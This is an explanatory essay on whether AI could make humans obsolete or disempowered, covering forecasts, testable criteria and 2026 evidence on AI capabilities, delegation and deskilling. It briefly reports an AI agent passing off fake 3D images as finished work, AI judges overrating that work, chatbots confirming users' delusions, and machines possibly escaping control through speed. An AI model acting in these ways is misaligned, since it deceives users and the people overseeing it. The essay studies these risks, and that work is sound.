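Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without affecting its path. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, contrasts this with an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, but anyone who spread it can now cite the failure as proof. In a footnote Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

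Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a useful test: whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. He also requires that at least some of those involved mistakenly think their belief only reflected the facts. Suppose students hear that software will soon read every X-ray, and stop training as radiologists. Hospitals run short of radiologists and buy the software, though it is not yet as good as they are. Everyone then concludes that the forecast was right, but if the students had ignored it, the hospitals would have had enough radiologists.

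A forecast of human obsolescence could also provoke people into preventing it. Jedlička's "social singularity" would work this way, though he doesn't count every protest or delay, only a response strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. People's beliefs may matter more here than the facts. Workers who blame AI for lay-offs that bad management caused may still organise against it.

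The same prediction can lead different people to act in opposite ways. Biggs notes that Marxism, which predicted that capitalism would end in revolution, could inspire its believers to start one. Jedlička adds that it also gave its opponents something to organise against. A forecast that machines will replace humans might likewise lead investors to build them faster, some workers to resist, and others to give up.

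Nobody knows which effect would be strongest. Jedlička thinks the timing and outcome of any upheaval are hard to predict, since revolutions have often surprised even their participants. Biggs explains why such effects are difficult to measure. Doctors can compare patients given a dummy pill with patients given nothing, but no one can give half the world's countries a gloomy forecast and the other half a cheerful one. Researchers could still study the smaller steps, for example by showing a forecast to some students and comparing their career plans with those of others.

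A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose the chance of obsolescence would be 80 per cent if she said nothing, and that every 10 percentage points in her published forecast alarm people enough to lower that chance by 5 points. If she publishes 80 per cent, the chance falls to 40. If she publishes 40, it is 60. Only a forecast of about 53 per cent would be correct once people had heard it. Now suppose the chance would be 30 per cent if she said nothing, but her forecast makes people give up, raising the chance by 5 points for every 10 she publishes. The correct forecast would then be 60 per cent. In practice she would not know the size of either effect, or which one to expect.

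### How people misuse the label

Calling a question open is an easy way to dismiss a warning. A minister can say that experts disagree about obsolescence and that the government will act once they agree. By then the country may have lost the people who could do the work without machines. Tobacco companies used a similar argument for decades, insisting that the link between smoking and cancer was still unproven. People who issue warnings can also misuse the label, by treating a disaster as likely because nobody has ruled it out.

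Both sides can also use the question's openness to avoid being proved wrong. People who predict obsolescence can respond to each year of full employment by saying that the process is slow, while people who deny it can respond to each new machine ability by saying that the essential human contribution lies elsewhere. Either side might be right, but they could give these replies whatever happened. Each side can fix this by stating in advance what observation, by what date, would count against its view.

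Forecasters can excuse a failed prediction by saying that their warning prevented the outcome, and this excuse is especially good because it is sometimes true. When the year 2000 arrived without the widespread computer failures that many had feared, some people credited the expensive repairs and others decided that the danger had been exaggerated. A forecaster who says that her warning saved humanity from obsolescence needs more evidence than the fact that humans are still in charge. She needs to show who acted on the warning, what they did differently, and why machines would probably have taken over otherwise.

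## How can the question be framed so that evidence can test it?

On 1 April 2000, between 700 and 800 people attended a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it. A year earlier, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had each published a book predicting that computers would overtake people intellectually in the coming century, according to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. The speakers' answers were hard to compare because they were mostly answering different questions, although the title's date and yes-or-no form made it look easy to test.

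According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. Moravec expected machines to outstrip human intelligence within the century, although the household robots he was then planning would be about as clever as a guppy. John Holland, a computer scientist, replied that software was improving far more slowly than hardware, and that a lizard has to solve harder problems than a chess player. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared engineered germs, self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots, and wanted people to stop developing them. Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology, answered that bad people would develop them anyway. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, said that humans would live alongside many kinds of machine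 intelligence and that this would make them freer.

Kelly could still be right even if Kurzweil's price forecast proved exactly correct. The speakers' agreement that intelligent machines were possible is also weak evidence, because Hofstadter deliberately invited people who took machine minds seriously. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report by an audience member, gives Hofstadter's underlying question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093 or 2493. Whether machines have replaced humanity depends partly on who counts as "we".

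### Kelly takes the question apart

In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, published on his blog The Technium, Kelly examined the title one word at a time, starting at the end. Counting 25 years to a generation, he put 2100 four generations away and the founding of Jericho, the oldest city, about 400 generations back. He wrote that if people turned into robots by 2100, civilised humans would have had the shortest lifespan of any species in history. But civilised humans aren't a species, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations. Even if our past were short, that would not guarantee a longer future.

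He expected the word "humanity" to cause the most trouble, because people would spend the century arguing about what a human is. For "robots" he borrowed Moravec's comparison with children, whom parents must train and then let go. He thought "spiritual" machines would resemble aliens more than artificial people, and pointed out that nobody feels threatened by a calculator that is better at arithmetic. For "will" he predicted that people would build robots mostly to do what people don't want to do. That prediction looks weaker now that companies sell AI that writes songs and stories, which many people enjoy doing themselves.

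His argument about "replace" is the easiest to check. "Replacement is a very rare position in nature," he wrote. Most new species find a new niche instead of taking an occupied one, and most extinctions have other causes, such as comets and changes in climate. He concluded that humans were unlikely to become obsolete.

### Is replacement rare in nature?

Records of recent extinctions support half of this. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) counted 279 species and subspecies of bird lost since 1500. Where invasive species contributed, they ate the birds in 117 cases, damaged habitats in 31, spread disease in 29 and competed with the birds in only 6. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports a similar pattern for other groups of animals and plants.

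So newcomers rarely replace other species by filling the same role better, but they do cause many extinctions. *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, reports that invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. These figures cover a period in which people carried rats and cats around the world, so they may not be typical of the history of life.

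Older cases are harder to judge. Palaeontologists once thought that bivalves, the group that includes clams, had outcompeted the brachiopods, which also live in two-part shells. *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* finds that the rates at which the two groups gained and lost members don't fit that explanation. Researchers still disagree about how often competition explains such changes, according to *The old and the new plankton*. *When fossil clades 'compete'* explains that fossils rarely preserve evidence of the competition itself.

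Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, used a nearly complete record of steam locomotives, covering about 16,000 designs, to see how they changed as rivals appeared. Electric trams arrived in 1881, cheap cars in 1901 and diesel locomotives in 1925. Production of steam locomotives almost stopped after the Second World War. Strotz and Lieberman suggest that one group may drive out another only if the two do almost exactly the same job and the older one has no new niche to move into.

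That is a more useful guide than Kelly's general rule. AGI would overlap almost completely with human workers, so the outcome would depend on whether people had another way to support themselves, such as owning the machines or doing work that customers want from a human. We can't learn that from the two million species Kelly mentions, or from locomotives, which could not own the diesels that replaced them.

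The history of steam locomotives shows how an average can mislead. After 1881 the average pulling power of new steam designs rose much faster than before, because electric trams took over light suburban work and left steam with the heavy trains. Anyone who looked only at that average in 1910 might have thought steam was thriving. The better sign of trouble came around 1921, when steam began to lose the lightest work to motor vehicles as well. Edhan and Hellman's model suggests that average pay could mislead in the same way.

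### Saying what would count

To make the question testable, people need to replace its vague words with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for which observations would count as yes or no. Each criterion should specify a measurement, a threshold and a date, so that people who disagree about the future would still agree on whether the criterion had been met.

A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. A country would meet one test in the forecasting question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* if, for a year, AI systems legally restricted access to certain housing or jobs for more than 5 per cent of its citizens. One reader complained that this was far from what most people would understand by the term. A country that let software allocate public housing might pass the test, even if voters had approved the system and could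 abolish it at the next election, while one whose ministers signed whatever their AI advisers drafted might not.

Influence is especially hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) represents it by a number called H_agency, which is 0 if people have no meaningful influence and 1 if they have strong influence. A high score doesn't require people to supervise every action, but they must be able to shape the machines' important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

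Sienicki and Sienicki say that the scale is not calibrated, so nobody can yet work out whether a country scores 0.6 or 0.4. The scale also doesn't show how influence is shared. If each person had a score, an oligarchy where 1 per cent of people had full influence and the rest had none would have the same average as a country where everybody scored 0.01 and nobody was really in charge.

More mathematical measures have other faults. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticises one, POWER, for confusing control with luck. Someone who receives a generous income whatever she does would score highly on it without being able to change anything. Another measure, empowerment, is based on how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about. It measures control but ignores whether people can get anything they care about. Three switches give eight combinations, and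 the score is the same whether they control three lamps or a nation's budget.

Several simpler tests would be more practical, as Sienicki and Sienicki also suggest. For example, testers could plant errors in a machine's decisions and count how many the human reviewers catch. If we only count how often reviewers overrule the machine, we can't tell a careless reviewer from one whose machine is nearly always right.

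### Splitting the question into steps

A large question is easier to examine as a chain of smaller ones. The table divides lasting disempowerment into four steps, with possible criteria and probabilities chosen only for illustration. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | What would count as yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do nearly all work more cheaply | By 2100 they can do at least 95 of 100 paid tasks, picked at random from a list made in 2026, as well as people and for less money | 0.8 |
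| People leave most decisions to machines | By 2100 people catch fewer than half of the errors that testers plant in the decisions of large organisations | 0.7 |
| Ownership and votes fail to preserve influence | By 2100, when AI-run organisations oppose a policy that two-thirds of voters have wanted for five years, the policy usually fails | 0.4 |
| The loss is not reversed | Attempts to change this fail for the next 50 years | 0.5 |

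The chance that all four happen is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.112

or about 11 per cent. If the third probability is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the result doubles to about 22 per cent. Raising the first from 0.8 to certainty would add less than 3 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who wanted a better estimate would learn more by studying how ownership and votes work than by studying how capable machines will become.

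The 0.112 looks more exact than it is. If every probability might be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent. Anybody can also make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps that each seem very likely, at 0.8, have a combined probability of only 11 per cent.

Each probability also depends on the steps before it, which is easy to forget. Suppose there is an even chance that competition will be fierce. If it is, there is a 0.9 probability that people leave most decisions to machines and a 0.7 probability that ownership and votes fail. If competition is mild, the figures are 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, the same as in the table. But when people leave most decisions to machines, competition is more likely to be fierce, so the chance that ownership and votes fail is about 0.49. With 0.49 in place of 0.4, the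 chain gives nearly 14 per cent.

### Paths that the chain leaves out

People could lose their influence without going through all four steps. For example, machines might escape human control through speed alone, as Clarke suggested, before they could do nearly all work. Suppose that in the 20 per cent of futures where the first step fails, people have a one in four chance of losing their influence for good in some such way. That adds 5 percentage points and brings the total to about 16 per cent. A sudden takeover might add more.

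Sienicki and Sienicki warn about the opposite omission, in which people count disasters and forget slow decline. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. The chance that at least one of them happens is

p × (1 − Q) + r

where p is the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens, and r is the chance of reaching one of them without it. They give no estimates. But if p were 10 per cent, Q were 80 per cent and r were 8 per cent, the total would be 10 per cent. Someone who looked only at catastrophes would get 2.

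Gradual loss through delegation belongs in r. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this path in three stages: people transfer important authority to machines, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. They argue that each stage needs its own evidence, since people often delegate and keep the ability to change their minds.

They also point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. This is a weakness of the fourth criterion in the table, because people might regain their influence in the fifty-first year. The criterion measures a very long loss, which is probably the most anybody could observe. To argue that the loss was permanent, someone would also have to explain what prevented people from reversing it.

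### How much an observation is worth

Even a well-designed criterion for 2100 doesn't much help someone who has to decide what to do now. Earlier observations can help, but only if they are more likely under one view of the future than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio.

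Suppose the labour share stays roughly stable this year. Someone who expects people to keep their influence might have given that a 95 per cent chance. Someone who expects lasting disempowerment might have given it 90 per cent, because the share should fall sharply only after machines can do most work. The ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, lowers the 11.2 per cent estimate from the chain to 10.7 per cent. A stable labour share is therefore only slight evidence against lasting disempowerment, although people often cite it as reassurance.

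Now suppose that AI has become better and cheaper than officials at deciding who qualifies for benefits, and that several countries pass laws requiring a person to make the final decision. Assume a 20 per cent chance that most of these laws will still be working five years later if people are heading for lasting disempowerment, and a 70 per cent chance if they aren't. If most of the laws are still working then, the estimated chance of lasting disempowerment falls from 11.2 to 3.5 per cent. Otherwise, it rises to 25 per cent.

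The second observation is more informative because it tests the disputed mechanism under pressure. Keeping the laws has disadvantages, machines are a tempting alternative, and the two sides expect different results. Rising scores on AI tests don't separate the two sides, because people who expect good outcomes and people who expect bad ones both predict them. The cases still need to be counted carefully. If ten countries copied the same law and all repealed it after the same election campaign, that would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

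Government revenue from AI is a plausible indicator, but it can fall short. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI according to how much text it processes, makes much the same argument as Drago and Laine about governments that live on AI revenue. It cites oil states, including Oman, where it claims that most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the enormous fall in child deaths in Oman after 1971. AI revenue would also rise in a country that taxed AI heavily and spent the money on its people. A better test would be to follow countries as their AI revenue grew and check whether their governments spent less on schools and hospitals or became less likely to do what voters wanted.

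Researchers can test recovery on a small scale too. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day each year, with safeguards for patients, and record how much of its normal work the staff could do. This would test Butler's question about giving up machines by experiment. A good result would not prove that a whole country could cope for a year, but if the staff managed less each year, the hospital would be losing its ability to go back to working without AI.

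### Four hypotheses and what they predict

Rival hypotheses are easiest to compare if they make predictions about the same measurements. The table compares four hypotheses this way, assuming that machines can do most office work by 2035. The numbers are illustrative and based on the arguments in earlier sections, but none of the people who made those arguments has endorsed the numbers.

| Measurement in 2035 | Loss through delegation | Influence kept through ownership and law | Merger | Social resistance |
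|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share in rich countries, compared with 2025 | At least 5 points lower | At least 5 points lower | Less than 5 points lower | Less than 5 points lower where protests succeed |
| Part of AI profits that reaches the poorer half of households | Under 5% | Over 20% | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Under 20% | Over 60% | Over 60% with implants, under 20% without | Over 60% where protesters have won human review |
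| Laws requiring human decisions that still work after five years | Under a quarter | Over three quarters | No clear prediction | Over three quarters, mostly won by protest |
| Healthy people with brain implants for work | Under 100,000 | Under 100,000 | Over 10 million | Under 100,000 |
| Working days lost to strikes over AI | Less than twice the 2025 figure | Less than twice the 2025 figure | Less than twice the 2025 figure | At least ten times the 2025 figure |

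The second row would distinguish between the first two hypotheses, but the labour share would not, because people can lose wages and still receive the profits. Social resistance and influence through law could both leave strong laws in place, so whether strikes came first would help tell them apart. Both could be right if protesters won laws that courts then enforced for decades. The four hypotheses therefore don't exclude one another, and their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. Different hypotheses might come true in different countries.

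The row on implants tests only Kurzweil's kind of merger. Rainey describes AI-run firms where nobody would need an implant, so researchers would have to look instead for companies that copied their AI systems and routines from one site to another.

All four hypotheses could also be wrong. If machines could do most office work in 2035 and the labour share had risen by 5 points, every prediction in the first row would have failed, and people would need to look for a mistake that all four share. If machines still couldn't do most office work by then, most of the table couldn't be tested until later, and a high labour share in 2035 would be as uninformative as a stable one is today.

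## What has been observed so far?

Researchers have measured what machines can do much more thoroughly than what happens to people who rely on them. Researchers can test an AI system on a task in a day or two, whereas a loss of human influence might take years to show. Most of the evidence up to December 2026 is therefore about what AI systems can do and what people delegate to them. Little of it is about whether people are losing influence, and almost none is about whether they could get it back.

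### What machines can do

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI agents can do paid work from start to finish. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on an update to the index. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

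The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later reported 41.3 per cent. Better working arrangements, as well as better models, contributed to the rise up to July. A second AI system checked the work of the agents tested that month as a fussy client would and sent it back for correction. The leading model also had a budget of 150 dollars per project, compared with 50 for its rivals.

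The organisers also tried replacing the human judges with AI, and the AI judges overestimated one model's success almost threefold. In one project, that model had submitted fake pictures of a 3D object. A judge could discover this only by opening the file and inspecting the object. A company that relied on AI to check AI's work could therefore badly misjudge its quality.

The index measures only agents' ability to do the work. Each project comes with a finished brief and all the necessary files, so an agent never has to work out what a confused client wants. The results also don't show whether clients would choose an agent, or who would be to blame if its work failed.

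Ordinary office work has also proved difficult. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that employees of their research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models earned 65 per cent of the marks. In November, Hong tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Work that earns two-thirds of the marks may still save little time if somebody has to find and fix its faults.

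### How to read a 27-hour time horizon

METR's time horizons measure a narrower ability, mostly on software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

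Here t is the time an expert takes, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best public models now have an h of up to 27 hours. If k were 1, a model with an h of 27 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough for a programmer who can test the result, while a hospital that can't check it may need 98 per cent.

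Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

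The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizon itself. METR treats the human times as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful human attempts or none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

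Results have also become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method as models have succeeded at more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Doublings also do not all represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

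The horizons may be much shorter in everyday use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to infer from the 27-hour figure that companies can leave AI alone for three working days. The same companies report that AI is useful and their staff keep giving it more to do, so the gap doesn't show that progress has stopped.

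### What people have handed over

We can't infer how much work people delegate to AI from what it is able to do. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

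Surveys like these count users, so they don't show how many decisions people have handed over to AI. An accountant who asks a chatbot to improve an email and one who lets it prepare a client's whole tax return both count as users. A business may also count as a user when only one office uses AI. To measure delegation properly, a survey would have to ask which decisions employees no longer make and how often they change what the machine proposes.

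Personal agents go further because they can act without waiting for a request. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts their owner connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

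Ten million accounts show that people are curious about delegating everyday decisions, but not how many decisions they have delegated. Someone who set up Muse in September might never have let it buy anything. It would be more useful to know how much agents spend without their owners' approval and how many purchases owners return. For now, an unhappy owner can easily reverse the delegation by disconnecting the agent and doing her own shopping.

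### Asking a chatbot how to live

People were already leaving some personal decisions to AI before these agents arrived. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI systems read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked with the ratings and with summaries of groups of similar conversations. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

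They looked for three ways a conversation might lead someone away from the truth or from her own values. They rated each for its potential to do this, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the AI had written.

| What the AI might distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
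|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to say what is right | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to the AI | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one.

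The rarest results are also the easiest to get wrong. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings came within one step on a four-step scale, so it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, two-thirds of the reported figure for beliefs. However, the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it.

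Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of approving ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

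This weakens Boudry's hope that customers will domesticate AI by choosing the systems that serve them well, because customers can only reward what they notice. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a scoring system that Anthropic uses in training would give the harmful answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not make harmful ones much more or less common. Training of this kind would therefore not necessarily make the problem worse, but it would not correct it.

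In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users might have begun to trust AI with more personal matters, or better models might have made fewer obvious mistakes. In the second case, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about mistakes, so conversations about personal trouble would have made up a larger share of those rated.

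Sharma and colleagues measured what they call "situational disempowerment", which is narrower than disempowerment in the usual sense. For example, if a chatbot misleads someone about her boyfriend, she still has her salary and her vote. The results therefore bear mainly on delegation. They would also bear on influence if many people took their political opinions or business decisions from the same few systems, but the study didn't measure whether people do.

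### Are people losing influence?

The best evidence from the labour market concerns bargaining power. In a working paper summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7 per cent. Freelancers' education, job history, profile and client ratings also became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

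If clients care less about who does a job and more about the price, an experienced freelancer has less power to refuse a bad offer. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this kind of loss when machines can do part of the work. Another possible explanation is that clients care about skill as much as before but trust profiles less, because freelancers can now use AI to write impressive ones. That can't explain everything, because a chatbot can't invent a job history or client ratings on the platform. Freelancers also compete with strangers all over the world, so we may learn little from their experience about nurses or civil servants.

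Some freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on research with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that demand was shifting between kinds of work. Both sets of results could be right if clients pay more to people who can work with AI and less to those whose work it imitates. We can't tell from either how long a human partner will remain useful.

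The US labour share has fallen, but AI can't be the main reason, because much of the fall came long before chatbots. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8 per cent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025. That was the lowest since its records began in 1947, and down from more than 60 per cent in 2000. The figure is also partly an estimate, because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay and how much is profit. Even a large fall caused by AI would not by itself show that people had lost influence.

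### Uploads and listeners

Culture offers a clearer case of machines producing a lot without yet having much influence. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October. On peak days, these made up more than half of all new tracks. However, they attracted only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

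Uploads measure supply, so they rise when songs become cheap to make, even if nobody wants to hear them. Streams are closer to a measure of demand, which matters more for whether machines are replacing musicians in people's lives. But streams exaggerate demand, because fraudsters use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks received 2 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those were fake, genuine streams of AI tracks would be 0.3 per cent of all streams.

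The contrast between AI tracks' share of uploads (half) and of streams (1 to 3 per cent) is still a little misleading. New tracks compete with everything already on the service, including decades of famous recordings, so most new songs by humans also get few listeners. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience. Another service could recommend them because they were cheaper, and its listeners might not object. The figures also leave out songs people made with some help from AI.

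So far, the music figures support Davidson's argument that people would keep control of culture as long as they were its audience. They also show that a company can set a rule to protect human musicians and make it work. But they don't show whether Kulveit is right that whoever produces most of culture will eventually shape what people want. To test that, researchers would have to follow listeners' tastes for years, preferably on services with different rules about AI.

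### Do promises of human control count?

Political resistance is evidence that people still have influence, at least if it changes what happens. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

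The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if both governments meant it, "involved" could describe an officer who spends an hour examining one target or an officer who approves a hundred an hour. These statements show that the leaders of two rival countries want to be seen keeping control, but they don't yet show whether either would accept a military disadvantage to keep it.

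### Could people go back?

The closest evidence on reversibility comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

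A plausible explanation is that doctors grew used to the machine pointing things out and looked less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else might have changed. The doctors were also busier, and tired doctors may miss more. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The detection rate with AI was only about 25 per cent, lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed as well.

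Even if AI caused the whole decline, the loss might not be permanent. The researchers didn't follow the doctors through a long period without AI to see whether they recovered. If a few weeks of practice restored their old detection rate, the hospitals could return to working without AI whenever they liked. But that practice would not be enough for younger doctors who had never learned to do the examination unaided.

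*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a later experiment on learning, in which 52 programmers were asked to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who let it write the code. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but the experiment covered only one short session, and the programmers could have learned the rest later.

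Results from schools are similar but sparse. A Stanford review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

A lost skill matters only if somebody will need it. Sharma and colleagues point out that people with satellite navigation can lose the ability to steer by the stars without becoming disempowered. If a doctor gets worse at finding adenomas without AI, that is a serious problem if the system fails or if she is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the system never failed and nobody had to check it, her patients would be no worse off, although one fewer person could do the work without it.

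### When schools take the machines away

Schools have provided a small version of Butler's test, in which people try to give the machines up. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

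The bans bear on influence because they show that public bodies can still refuse a technology that companies are keen to sell. They also bear on reversibility, but schools are an easy case because teachers still know how to teach without AI, and a school that bans it doesn't quickly lose its pupils to a cheaper rival. An insurance firm that gave up AI would have neither advantage. Announcing a ban also doesn't show that pupils have stopped using AI, since they can still have a chatbot write their essays at home. A better test would be whether the bans are still in force and working after several years in which other districts have allowed AI.

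### Could machines reproduce without people?

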